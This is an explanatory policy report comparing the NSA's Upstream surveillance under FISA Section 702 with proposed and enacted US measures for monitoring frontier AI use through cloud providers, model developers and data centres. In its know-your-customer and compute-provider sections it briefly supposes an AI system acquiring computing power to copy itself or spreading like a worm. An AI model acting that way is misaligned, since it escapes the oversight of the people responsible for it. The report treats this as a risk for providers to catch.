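# NSA Upstream collection as a precedent for monitoring frontier AI use through cloud providers

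## What Upstream collection is and why it is compared with monitoring AI use

Upstream collection is a form of US foreign-intelligence surveillance in which the National Security Agency (NSA) collects selected communications from the traffic crossing telecommunications networks inside the United States. The companies that run those networks must help. The legal basis is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 2008 provision that let the government target foreigners abroad without seeking court approval for each one. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Orders already issued under it stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

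Governments face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Someone who wants a powerful AI model's help in building a weapon or breaking into a network will often reach that model through an American company, and the government cannot see the exchange directly. Rules and proposals therefore call for the companies that rent out computing hardware, and the companies that build the models, to identify, monitor or report their customers. Upstream is an obvious comparison because the US government has used private companies' position in a network for more than two decades to find a few communications among a great many, and because the public record is remarkably full for a secret programme.

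### What Upstream takes from the network

When someone sends an email, their device breaks it into packets, small blocks of data that travel separately. These packets may take different routes, mixed in with other people's packets, and the receiving device puts the message back together. Much of the journey runs over the internet backbone, which consists of high-capacity lines within the country and a fairly small number of undersea and overland circuits that carry traffic across its borders. These border circuits are usually called "chokepoint" cables, the term used in the Fourth Circuit's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* (2021), a federal appeals ruling in a suit by the foundation behind Wikipedia. Someone listening at a chokepoint can pick up traffic from many services without dealing with any of them.

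The NSA picks a person it wants to follow and looks for that person's selectors, which are identifiers such as an email address or a phone number. Names and words like "bomb" cannot be selectors. The agency sends the selector to a network company. On the chosen circuit, one filter discards traffic that appears to begin and end inside the United States, and a second searches the remaining traffic for the selector. Only traffic that passes both filters goes into the NSA's databases.

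Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, confirmed this sequence in a declaration to the court, and also confirmed that the NSA was "monitoring at least one circuit carrying international Internet communications". He claimed secrecy for nearly everything else, including which companies take part, where the equipment is and how much traffic it handles, so outsiders know very little about the scale of each step.

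The equipment captures "transactions", which are sets of packets that a device on the internet can interpret together. A transaction may contain one email or several, and if any message in it matches a selector, the NSA gets the whole transaction. Until 2017 the agency also did "abouts" collection, taking messages that mentioned a selector but were neither to nor from the target. In 2024 Congress barred the NSA from resuming the practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

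Critics of Upstream and the government disagree about when surveillance begins. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, breaks Upstream into four steps: copy the stream, filter out domestic traffic, search the contents, and store the matches. The government counts a communication as "acquired" only at the last step, while critics say the intrusion happens well before then. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia v NSA Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2021) likens the programme to a government agent who opens every letter at a mail centre before deciding which to keep. Henning Schulzrinne, an internet expert for the government, answered that a router could in theory copy only part of the traffic on a link, so the NSA need not copy everything. He had no access to classified information, so his evidence does not establish what the agency actually does. The same disagreement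 arises with AI when a program reads every customer's request and passes on one in a million.

### How PRISM differs

Section 702 supported a second method, PRISM, which people often confuse with Upstream. In PRISM, or downstream, collection, the government gets messages from the online service that holds the target's account. The fullest official description of both methods is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014). It illustrates PRISM with an invented suspect, John Target, who has an email account with an invented American company. In the example, the NSA decides that he is a foreigner abroad who uses the account for terrorism. The FBI, acting for the NSA, gives the address to the company, which hands over every message to or from it until the government withdraws the request.

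In mid-2011 PRISM supplied 91 per cent of the internet communications that the NSA acquired under Section 702, while Upstream collected about 26.5 million internet transactions a year. Upstream was valuable because it could collect a target's messages when they crossed an American cable, even if he used a foreign email company that no American order could bind. The company did not need to know about the collection. Upstream also covered telephone calls. As of 2014 its raw data stayed with the NSA, while the CIA and the FBI could receive copies of PRISM data.

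Both methods also collect messages from people whom nobody has targeted. If an American writes to John Target, the NSA collects that message too. This is usually called incidental collection, and it accounts for a large part of the dispute over Section 702, because agencies could later search the stored messages for Americans.

### From a secret order to a statute

The practice predates the law that came to govern it. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect the contents of certain international communications without warrants, and to gather records about calls and internet messages in bulk. He renewed the authorisation roughly every thirty to sixty days until 2007, each time on a finding that an extraordinary emergency still existed. In 2009 the inspectors general of the agencies involved observed that the programme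 had become less and less of a temporary response to the attacks.

The *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005. On 20 January 2006, Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, brought evidence of how it worked to EFF's office in San Francisco, as Cohn recalls in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'*. Klein testified that the light signal in fibre-optic cables at an AT&T building had been "split", so that an exact copy of the data went to the NSA. EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility* traces the copy to Room 641A, and cites a former adviser to the US communications regulator who judged the equipment there well suited to capturing and analysing large volumes of data. Klein could describe the wiring he saw, but could not show what the NSA kept once the copy reached the room. His testimony is still the closest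 the public has come to seeing the physical tap, because the government treats the names of participating companies as a state secret.

After the programme was exposed, the Bush administration took it to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which sits in secret. One judge approved it in January 2007. In May a different judge required the court, rather than the government, to find probable cause for the particular foreign phone numbers and email addresses. Officials told Congress this had degraded their collection. They were also seeking individual court orders for other foreigners who used American services, and complained that the paperwork slowed or stopped them.

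Congress responded in August 2007 with the Protect America Act, a temporary law that dropped the requirement for individual court orders and expired the following February. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 replaced it with Section 702. As a rough measure of the change, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that the court approved 2,371 applications for traditional FISA surveillance and searches in 2007 and 1,329 in 2009.

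Most of the public learned of Section 702 only in June 2013, when newspapers published classified documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. In a report a year later, the oversight board judged the programme valuable and found no evidence of intentional abuse. The board also concluded that some features, including the unknown volume of Americans' messages it collected and "abouts" collection, pushed the programme close to the limit of what the Constitution allows.

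### The chain of authority

In the first of four steps for collection under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sign a certification that lasts up to a year. It names kinds of information rather than individuals. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Director's office lists the topics approved so far: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, the drug trade. The certification comes with written procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies have stored.

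The FISC then reviews whether the package complies with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. If the court approves, the government can send a directive, a written order to assist, to an "electronic communication service provider", the legal category of company that Section 702 covers. The company may challenge the directive before the FISC and appeal to a Court of Review. Once a directive is in place, the NSA picks its targets, sends out selectors and begins collecting.

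The main difference between Section 702 and ordinary FISA surveillance is that the court never sees the list of Section 702 targets. In ordinary FISA surveillance, a judge must find probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2025 the government had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702, and 606 under the parts of FISA that require an individual finding. Judges could not review the larger number one by one, which is the government's practical argument for having the court approve the programme instead of each target. This makes it especially important that the judges understand how the programme works.

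### Who can see what a customer does with AI

Large AI models run on specialised chips in data centres. Cloud providers own this hardware and rent it out. Model developers train models and usually offer them to customers, often running them on hardware rented from a cloud provider. Customers use a model by typing into an app or through an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Some companies, such as Google, are both cloud providers and model developers.

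A customer can also download a model that its developer has published and run it on rented machines, without going through the developer. The cloud provider is then the only company that could notice how the model is used.

| Company | What it does | What it can ordinarily see |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone carrier (Upstream) | Moves traffic between networks | Packets in transit from many services |
| Online service (PRISM) | Holds the user's account | Its own users' stored messages |
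| Cloud provider | Rents out machines | Who pays, for how much hardware and for how long |
| Model developer | Runs the model | Each request and answer, and the account behind them |

A developer that scans its customers' requests looks more like the email company in PRISM than the carrier in Upstream, because it deals directly with its users and already handles their content. The cloud provider is closer to the carrier, because it supplies infrastructure to other companies' customers and may not know who they are. But the scanning resembles Upstream, since it searches everyone's traffic to find a few items, while PRISM starts with one named account.

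Upstream and AI monitoring differ most in what they search for. Upstream searches for the messages of a known person, but much AI monitoring has to search by content because it aims to find dangerous users whom nobody yet suspects. A program that scores requests for signs of bomb-making does roughly what the ban on keyword selectors kept the NSA from doing.

### Three meanings of "inherit"

The claim that AI monitoring would inherit something from Upstream can mean that the same statute already applies, that the same institutions would take charge, or that the same incentives would lead to similar results. Only the first is a question of law, which courts can settle by reading the statute. The other two are arguments by analogy, and their strength depends on how closely AI monitoring resembles Upstream.

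The statutory claim has some support. According to the Congressional Research Service, the companies that can receive a directive include any provider of computer storage or processing services to the public, which seems to describe a cloud company. In 2024 Congress added other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. But Section 702 also requires that the target be a foreigner abroad, that the purpose be foreign intelligence, and that the government choose each target individually. So even if an AI company falls within the definition, the natural use of a directive would be to obtain one foreign target's exchanges with a model. An order to monitor all customers for dangerous requests would need some other legal basis.

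Putting the NSA and the FISC in charge of monitoring AI use would take a new decision by Congress or a president. The option is attractive because they already have security clearances, technical staff and years of practice in giving secret orders to companies. If a civilian regulator did the work instead, the NSA's record would be much weaker evidence of what to expect.

The argument from incentives does not depend on a legal link. An agency that answers for attacks it failed to prevent will want to collect more, and a company that fears liability will prefer to comply. A measure adopted in an emergency also gains users who would not want to lose it. Upstream's history fits this account fairly well, since thirty-day authorisations gave way to a statute and a programme created in response to terrorism came to cover drugs. But Upstream was also scaled back. After the FISC found part of it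 unlawful in 2011, the NSA changed its rules and purged older data, and in 2017 the agency gave up "abouts" collection. Those corrections came after a court and an oversight system were in place. The presidential programme that began in 2001 had neither, and it ran for more than four years before a newspaper exposed it.

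## Rules and proposals for monitoring AI through its providers

How far AI monitoring would resemble Upstream depends on what companies must watch for and whom they must tell. American rules and proposals have so far concentrated on who uses advanced chips, how many, and for how long. A 2026 Senate bill would give the NSA access to powerful models before their release. None of the main rules or proposals requires companies to read the requests users send to a model, which are the closest equivalent of the messages Upstream collected.

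### What each company can see

Besides the cloud provider and the model developer, a third company, the data-centre operator, may handle a request to an AI model. It runs the building, including the power supply and network lines, and may house machines that belong to somebody else. A company that does all three jobs has all the information in the table.

| Company | Records it has anyway | What it can work out from them | What they do not show |
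|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | Power drawn, machines housed, network load | How large the installation is and when it is busy | Who the end users are and what the machines compute |
| Cloud provider | Customer's identity and payment details, chips rented, hours of use | Total compute used, and probably whether the customer is training a model or running one | Training data, prompts and answers |
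| Model developer | Account details, prompts and answers | Whether an account's requests form a suspicious pattern | What the user does with the answers |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what a cloud provider could learn from billing records and basic technical data about its hardware. It concluded that a provider could probably distinguish a large training run, in which a developer creates a model, from inference, in which a finished model answers requests. The provider could also measure how much compute each used. But it could not tell what data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

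A cloud provider might therefore notice that a customer is running a large model day and night, but not that someone is asking the model how to grow a pathogen. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data unreadable to the provider, will eventually let customers prove specific facts about their work without exposing the rest. That would need more research, and it would only work for customers who are willing to prove those facts, which excludes people planning an attack.

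### Checking who rents the chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) pointed to a gap in those controls. A company that could not buy a restricted chip could still use one over the internet, and American cloud providers had no duty to verify who the company was. Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, modelled on the one that requires banks to check their clients' identities.

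The rule would apply only to customers whose work requires more total operations than a set threshold. Cloud providers could calculate this total without much trouble because they already bill by the chip-hour and know how fast each chip runs. They would have to collect identifying information about these customers, look for fraud and keep records. They would also report to the Commerce Department any customer who matched a government "high-risk" profile, and would have to refuse service if the government ordered it. Officials would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

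Egan and Heim make a good security case for monitoring chip rentals instead of banning them. Once an exporter has shipped a chip, nobody can recall it, and its new owner can secretly combine it with others. A cloud provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time and can see how much computing power each customer uses. A complete ban would also push customers towards suppliers outside American control, where the US government would learn nothing about them.

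They also argue that the approach does not require sacrificing privacy, since the provider already has the usage figures. This argument is more convincing for measuring use than for reporting it. A customer who gives payment details to a cloud company has not given them to the Commerce Department. The "high-risk" profile would determine whose details the department received. A profile based on links to a foreign military would affect few people, but one based on nationality or an unusual research subject could affect a great many who had done nothing wrong.

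The scheme mainly concerns people who build models. Egan and Heim leave the large-scale use of finished models to other policies, so their rule would do little about someone who misuses a model through an ordinary account. They do mention that a customer could be an AI system trying to acquire computing power for itself, perhaps to make copies. A provider that required a real legal entity behind every large account would have a chance of stopping it.

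### Four jobs for a compute provider

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed a wider role for what they call compute providers. The term covers cloud companies and also firms such as Meta that supply large amounts of computing power to their own researchers. They describe four jobs:

- **Securer:** protects models and customers' data from theft and attack.
- **Record keeper:** stores high-level information about use, such as how much compute each customer consumed.
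- **Verifier:** checks customers' identities and tests some of their claims, for example that a training run stayed below a legal threshold.
- **Enforcer:** limits or cuts off service to customers who break the rules.

In this scheme, reporting to the government is separate from keeping records. A provider could keep records for years and disclose them only when a law required it, or after an incident that investigators needed to trace. Customers' privacy depends largely on this choice, because a record that stays with the company exposes the customer far less than one sent to a government database every month.

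The paper compares cloud providers to airlines and banks. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and banks do similar work to prevent money laundering. These are better precedents than Upstream for the first stages of compute monitoring, because the customer knows about the check and the company does it in its own name. A network company under an Upstream directive had to help the NSA find messages without alerting the person being followed. A provider acting as an enforcer, by contrast, interrupts the customer, who then knows that somebody has noticed.

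Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider's enforcement could include refusing to run an unlicensed model or switching off an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm. A mistake in enforcement would do more immediate damage than one in record keeping, because it could shut down a legitimate business that depended on the model.

Heim and colleagues also suggest extending record keeping and identity checks from foreign customers to domestic ones, because a developer in California can train a dangerous model as easily as one abroad. Section 702 barred the government from targeting Americans, whereas this plan would deliberately keep records on American companies. The threshold is meant to limit how many customers are covered, and they have in mind those whose computing work costs tens of millions of dollars or more. At that level, though not at a much lower one, the plan would cover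 a small group of well-advised companies and almost none of the private individuals whose messages Upstream collected incidentally.

The paper's definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, so the four jobs do not include reading what users type into a chatbot.

### The 2024 proposal on foreign training runs

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, adopted part of this programme. According to Heim and colleagues, it called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. It set a provisional threshold of 10^26 total training operations.

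In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put this into practice. American companies that rented out computing infrastructure would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's training run could produce a large model useful for malicious hacking. These reports to a civilian department would have described the customer and the run. Commerce published the plan for comment, whereas the public learned of the programme that became Upstream from a newspaper.

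President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, so the January 2024 proposal never bound cloud providers while the order stood. The revocation removed the instruction behind the reports on training runs. It did not rule out the identity checks, which also had a legal basis in an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

### The 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

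The gap that Egan and Heim described came from guidance issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. In January 2009 the bureau advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. It repeated the advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in a third country could therefore rent advanced American chips to a Chinese company that had no right to buy them.

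The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the bureau is still accepting comments. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau says it fears that rented chips could train and run models that help foreign militaries and intelligence services, for instance to develop weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyber-espionage.

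A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows that they will go to a data centre serving certain customers on a large scale. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must apply for one. Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The bureau decides applications case by case.

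To comply, data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking. The company must establish the customer's nationality and bears the legal risk of getting it wrong, whereas in Section 702 collection the NSA decided whether a target was a foreigner abroad.

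The rule applies once a customer group's access exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP rates a chip's speed by multiplying the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Including bit length stops a chip from getting a higher rating merely because it handles shorter, less precise numbers.

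Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of 15,840, according to figures from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that appear in *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The threshold in chips is then:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6

A data centre can provide up to 757 H200s to these customers without crossing the threshold. The number is the same for the older H100 because the two chips have equal processing performance, as the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out. The largest AI data centres house tens of thousands of such chips, so the rule covers customers well below the size of a leading developer.

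The 2026 rule also covers much smaller-scale computing than the 2023 order did. At 16-bit precision, a common format for training, 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A customer using all of that capacity continuously would need a little over four years to reach the order's provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. That threshold applied to the total operations in one training run, while the 2026 rule's limit applies to the capacity made available, whether the customer uses it to train a model or to run one that somebody else has trained.

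Dividing the chips among several buildings does not necessarily avoid the threshold, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share work and data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the bureau might treat them as one. The firm also describes some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable, so how the rule applies to those rentals may be disputed.

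The rule is about ownership and, with one partial exception, does not require anyone to examine what runs on the chips. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or posts for social-media users. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know at least roughly what its customer is doing, though asking the customer may be enough.

The bureau describes the new restriction as applying to overseas data centres, so chips that never leave the United States seem to fall outside it. A separate part of the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt from that requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. Both parts give the government information about companies and hardware,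 but not users' exchanges with a model.

### The Warner bills and the NSA

On 21 July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, announced a package of AI bills (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). One of them, S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would directly involve the NSA in overseeing AI.

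Under the bill, a company would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. This access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that largely determine how it behaves, and the configuration files and software needed to run it. The agency could then run the model on its own machines and query it without limit.

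The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health and safety, or that someone could modify to do so. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, would develop the tests for identifying these models. The NSA's director would choose at least one of the board's members. Developers would also have to register their frontier models with NIST before release.

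After testing, the NSA would share security guidance that the developer could follow or ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime." It also notes that the bill does not settle what happens if the NSA has not finished its tests after 21 days. A developer that failed to give access would get a warning and seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access, then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The fine would run for as long as the model was available without the NSA's guidance, even though the bill sets no deadline for the agency to issue it.

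S.5061 would give the NSA a great deal of information about the model, but it would not require anyone to hand over information about users, including prompts, answers and account details. This is close to the reverse of Upstream, in which the agency collected people's messages and had no particular interest in the machines that carried them. The choice of agency still matters because the NSA would gain regular contact with every leading American developer and detailed knowledge of its products, both of which would be useful if Congress later asked it to monitor how people used those products.

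A voluntary part of the bill comes closer to monitoring. The NSA would run a pilot programme, lasting at least three years, to share intelligence with American companies that provide AI or its supporting infrastructure to federal agencies. The programme is meant to protect the supply chain of models that the government buys, and most of its provisions cover information that the NSA gives to companies. But the bill's definition of "threat information" includes foreign adversaries' use of a company's products to run hacking campaigns or design weapons. A developer that discovered a foreign spy service among its customers could report it to the NSA and would be immune from lawsuits for doing so.

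Such reports could be valuable because the developer may be the only party that can see an attack being prepared. The bill states that it authorises no new collection of intelligence on Americans, and it requires the NSA to consult a civil-liberties officer. However, the section that creates the pilot does not expressly say whether a company may include customers' exchanges in a report, or what the company should do when an American appears in them.

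S.5061 imposes no separate duty on data centres, but another bill in the package, S.5054, would cover any facility with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it does AI work. According to King & Spalding's summary, existing facilities would report their electricity and water use, backup generation and related details to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency every year. New facilities would send estimates at least 180 days before opening. The agencies would publish the reports, and a company that knowingly failed to file or misled the agencies could face penalties of up to $100,000 a day.

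These disclosures cover a building's effect on its surroundings and would be a poor tool for finding dangerous users. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so 758 of them draw up to about half a megawatt, not counting cooling and other equipment. A data centre could cross the November rule's threshold while drawing only a few per cent of the power that would trigger a report under S.5054.

King & Spalding judged that Warner's two bills were unlikely to pass in their existing form before the end of the session. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reports that on 24 September Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests before release. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, developers may voluntarily submit models to the government for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Those that decline face no consequences.

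### Who has to read the requests

The schemes compel quite different things, and only the November rule currently imposes a binding duty.

| Scheme | Who would act | What they would provide | Who would receive it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYC proposal (Egan and Heim) | Cloud providers | Reports on high-risk customers | Commerce Department | Researchers' proposal |
| January 2024 proposed rule | US cloud providers | Reports on foreign customers' large training runs | Commerce Department | Not final when Trump revoked the 2023 order |
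| November 2026 chip rule | Exporters and data-centre operators | Licence applications, after checks on customers' ownership | Commerce Department | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Model developers | Models for testing | Federal government | Voluntary |
| S.5061 | Model developers | Models before release, and entries in a registry | NSA and NIST | Bill introduced July 2026 |
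| S.5054 | Data centres of 25 megawatts or more | Power and water figures | Energy and environment agencies, then the public | Bill introduced July 2026 |

The KYC proposal and the January 2024 rule would require companies to identify their customers and file reports. The November rule requires companies to investigate ownership and seek permission. S.5061 would require access to a model. None of them requires a company to inspect the content of its customers' requests, and whether Congress could constitutionally impose that duty is a separate question.

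Two other Senate efforts could lead to monitoring of content, though their stated aims don't mention it. S.5252, introduced on 5 August 2026, is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the key technical features of American models. PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th)* (2026) lists it as awaiting action in the Senate banking committee. One way to extract those features is to send a model a very large number of requests and train a rival on the answers. The developer's API is the natural place to detect this, so a duty to prevent extraction could become a duty to monitor API traffic, depending on how Congress writes it. This monitoring might look mainly at volume and repetition, which would intrude less on ordinary users than a search for dangerous subjects.

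In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. If courts came to regard scanning requests as a reasonable step, developers would have a strong reason to scan even though no statute explicitly required it.

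A government that wanted the content of AI requests would start from an easier position than the NSA did in 2001. Network carriers had no business reason to search their customers' emails for a foreign target's address, so Upstream needed special equipment on the cables. A model developer has to process every request in readable form to answer it, and many developers already scan requests for misuse for their own purposes. A reporting law for those developers would mainly have to specify which results go to the government and who must review them first.

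## How Upstream picks out communications, and how its filters failed

In Upstream, NSA analysts choose whom to look for, and machines on the network sort the traffic. The analysts picked the wrong person in a small share of cases. The machines caused larger errors. Although they worked as intended, they collected what were probably tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, along with many others that had nothing to do with a target.

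### Choosing a target

Collection starts with a lead, which may come from an informant, an earlier interception or a police investigation. The CIA and the FBI can also nominate targets, but the NSA decides whether to go ahead. An NSA analyst has to find a selector the target uses, then judge whether the target is a foreigner abroad and whether the selector is likely to yield intelligence on a topic the FISC has approved.

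The analyst has to check several sources, not just the lead, to settle nationality and location. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board confirmed in 2014 that this was not a "51% to 49% test", because the analyst had to resolve any conflicting evidence first. The standard was still lower than probable cause.

Analysts cited the documents that placed a target abroad, but they had to write much less about the target's intelligence value. They only had to name the foreign power or territory they hoped to learn about, and they usually added one sentence of explanation. The board recommended that analysts explain this value more fully. The procedures now require written, fact-based reasons for each selector, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

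Two senior analysts review each request before the selector goes to a company, and the Justice Department reviews it again afterwards. In 2013 the department examined a year of these decisions and found that in 0.4 per cent of them, the selector's user was an American or was in the United States when collection began. That figure covers only mistakes the NSA later noticed, and leaves out targets who travelled to the United States after collection started.

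The government's estimate of the number of targets has nearly quadrupled, from 89,138 for 2013 to 291,824 for 2024 and 349,823 for 2025. If analysts still made mistakes at the 2013 rate, about 1,400 of 350,000 targeting decisions would be wrong.

A target can be a person or an organisation. ODNI counts each selector as a separate target unless it knows that the same person uses several, so the total may overstate the number of people. The total also combines PRISM and Upstream, so it does not show how many people the NSA targets through Upstream.

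### From the cable to the database

Once a selector passes these checks, the NSA sends it to a network company that is under a directive. The government has confirmed the order of the next steps, but few of the details.

| Step | Who carries it out | What is still secret or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and checking a selector | NSA analysts | Who the targets are |
| Getting access to the traffic | A network company under a directive | Which companies take part, on which circuits, and whether the equipment copies all the traffic |
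| Removing domestic traffic | Filters that the NSA must use | How the filters work in detail and how much they remove |
| Searching for selectors | Collection devices that the NSA designed | Who operates the devices and how much traffic they search |
| Storing the matches | The NSA | How many transactions it now stores |

How much traffic the government handles depends on who operates the devices. If the company's staff run both filters and hand over only the matches, the government never holds anyone else's traffic, but if the NSA runs them, government equipment handles the messages of everyone whose traffic crosses the circuit. The oversight board said that the NSA designed the devices and that the companies were compelled to assist, which leaves both arrangements possible.

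The filter meant to remove domestic traffic relies at least partly on IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. If someone in Chicago emails a friend in Miami and mentions a target's email address, the filter should drop the message.

But an email usually travels in several legs, from the sender's computer to one server, then to another, and finally to the recipient. The routing information on each leg need only identify the machines at its two ends. If the Chicago email passes through a server in Germany, it looks like traffic between America and Germany when it crosses the Atlantic. The filter lets it through, and the device searching for selectors finds the target's address.

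The NSA also runs programs that check what it collects for anomalies, in case a technical fault is bringing in too much. Such a program would be unlikely to flag the Chicago email, because no equipment had malfunctioned.

### Whether scanning counts as searching

Most people whose traffic passes through these filters are of no interest to the NSA, and the equipment discards it. The dispute over when surveillance begins is about this discarded traffic. EFF's *Decoding 702* describes the programme as searching innocent Americans' communications without a warrant, while the government does not count the discarded traffic as "acquired".

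The critics have the stronger argument on the technical facts. The devices collected any transaction that contained a selector anywhere in it, so they had to examine message text as well as addresses. Even to search only senders and recipients, they would have had to look beyond the routing information, because it identifies machines rather than email accounts.

The government's case is stronger on the consequences. If a message never enters a database, analysts cannot find it there, and officials cannot quote it in a report or pass it to the police. Most of what people fear from surveillance happens after a message is stored. However, this protection lasts only as long as the list of selectors stays narrow. With a different list, the same equipment would pick out different people, and the people whose traffic it scans have no way to check what is on the list.

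The disagreement also affects how to read the official statistics. The 26.5 million transactions a year that the NSA collected in 2011 had already passed the filters. Every error rate from that period is a share of those stored transactions, so none measures how many people's messages the equipment examined and dropped.

### Messages that only mentioned a target

If a target ran a shop, "abouts" collection could have picked up an email between two customers that contained the shop's email address, even though the target neither sent nor received the message. The FISC accepted the practice in 2008, reasoning that the target was still the person who used the selector, even if the government knew nothing about the people writing to each other. It relied on a congressional report that defined a surveillance target as someone "about whom or from whom information is sought."

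PRISM collected no such messages, and neither did Upstream's collection of telephone calls. They came from searching internet traffic in transit, and in 2014 the oversight board called them largely an inevitable by-product of trying to collect everything a target sent or received. Some of a target's own activity matched only because a selector appeared inside the transaction. The NSA's equipment could not automatically distinguish this activity from an exchange between two other people who mentioned the target's address. The board concluded that the agency could not eliminate "abouts" collection without also losing a significant part of its targets' own messages.

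The practice risked collecting purely domestic messages, because a message that only mentions a target may have Americans at both ends. A message to or from a correctly chosen target always has a foreigner abroad at one end. The NSA therefore needed the IP filter to remove domestic messages from this collection, but the filter could miss those that went through foreign servers.

Judge John Bates wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011 that the court had approved collecting only specific categories of "abouts" messages. The court had since learned from the government that the devices collected any transaction that referred to a selector, even if it fell outside those categories.

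### Bundles of unrelated messages

The other fault came from collecting whole transactions, some of which bundle separate messages. When someone opens a webmail inbox, for example, the service may send several messages at once, and Upstream collected all of them if any one contained a selector.

The person opening the account, whom the NSA calls the "active user", is not necessarily the target. If he is the target, every message in the bundle is to or from him, and the NSA has collected roughly what it intended to. If the active user is someone who once received an email from the target, the bundle may contain that email and a dozen others about the user's work, family or health.

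In 2011 the NSA could separate the matching message from the rest only in limited cases. The oversight board doubted that better engineering would solve the problem for long. Online services keep changing how they package data, and users change their settings, so even a perfect filter would soon be out of date.

The two faults could also combine, because a passing mention of a selector in one message was enough to bring in a whole bundle.

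### What the 2011 sample found

The FISC wanted to know how many Americans' messages the NSA was collecting in this way, so the agency reviewed a sample by hand. According to the Justice Department's *Notice of Filing of Government's Supplement to Its Submissions* (2011), NSA statisticians drew 50,440 transactions at random from 13,256,067 Upstream transactions from January to June 2011. Experienced analysts spent about a month classifying them. Other analysts independently reviewed about ten in every 5,000, and the team leader spot-checked about one in a hundred. These checks found no disagreements.

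The sample contained 45,359 single messages and 5,081 bundles. The analysts sorted the bundles by active user, and the court converted the results into yearly estimates.

| Active user | Bundles in the sample | Court's estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 713 | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Someone else, abroad | 2,668 | At least 1.3 million |
| Someone else, in the United States | 17 | 7,000 to 8,000 |
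| Unknown | 224 | 97,000 to 140,000 |

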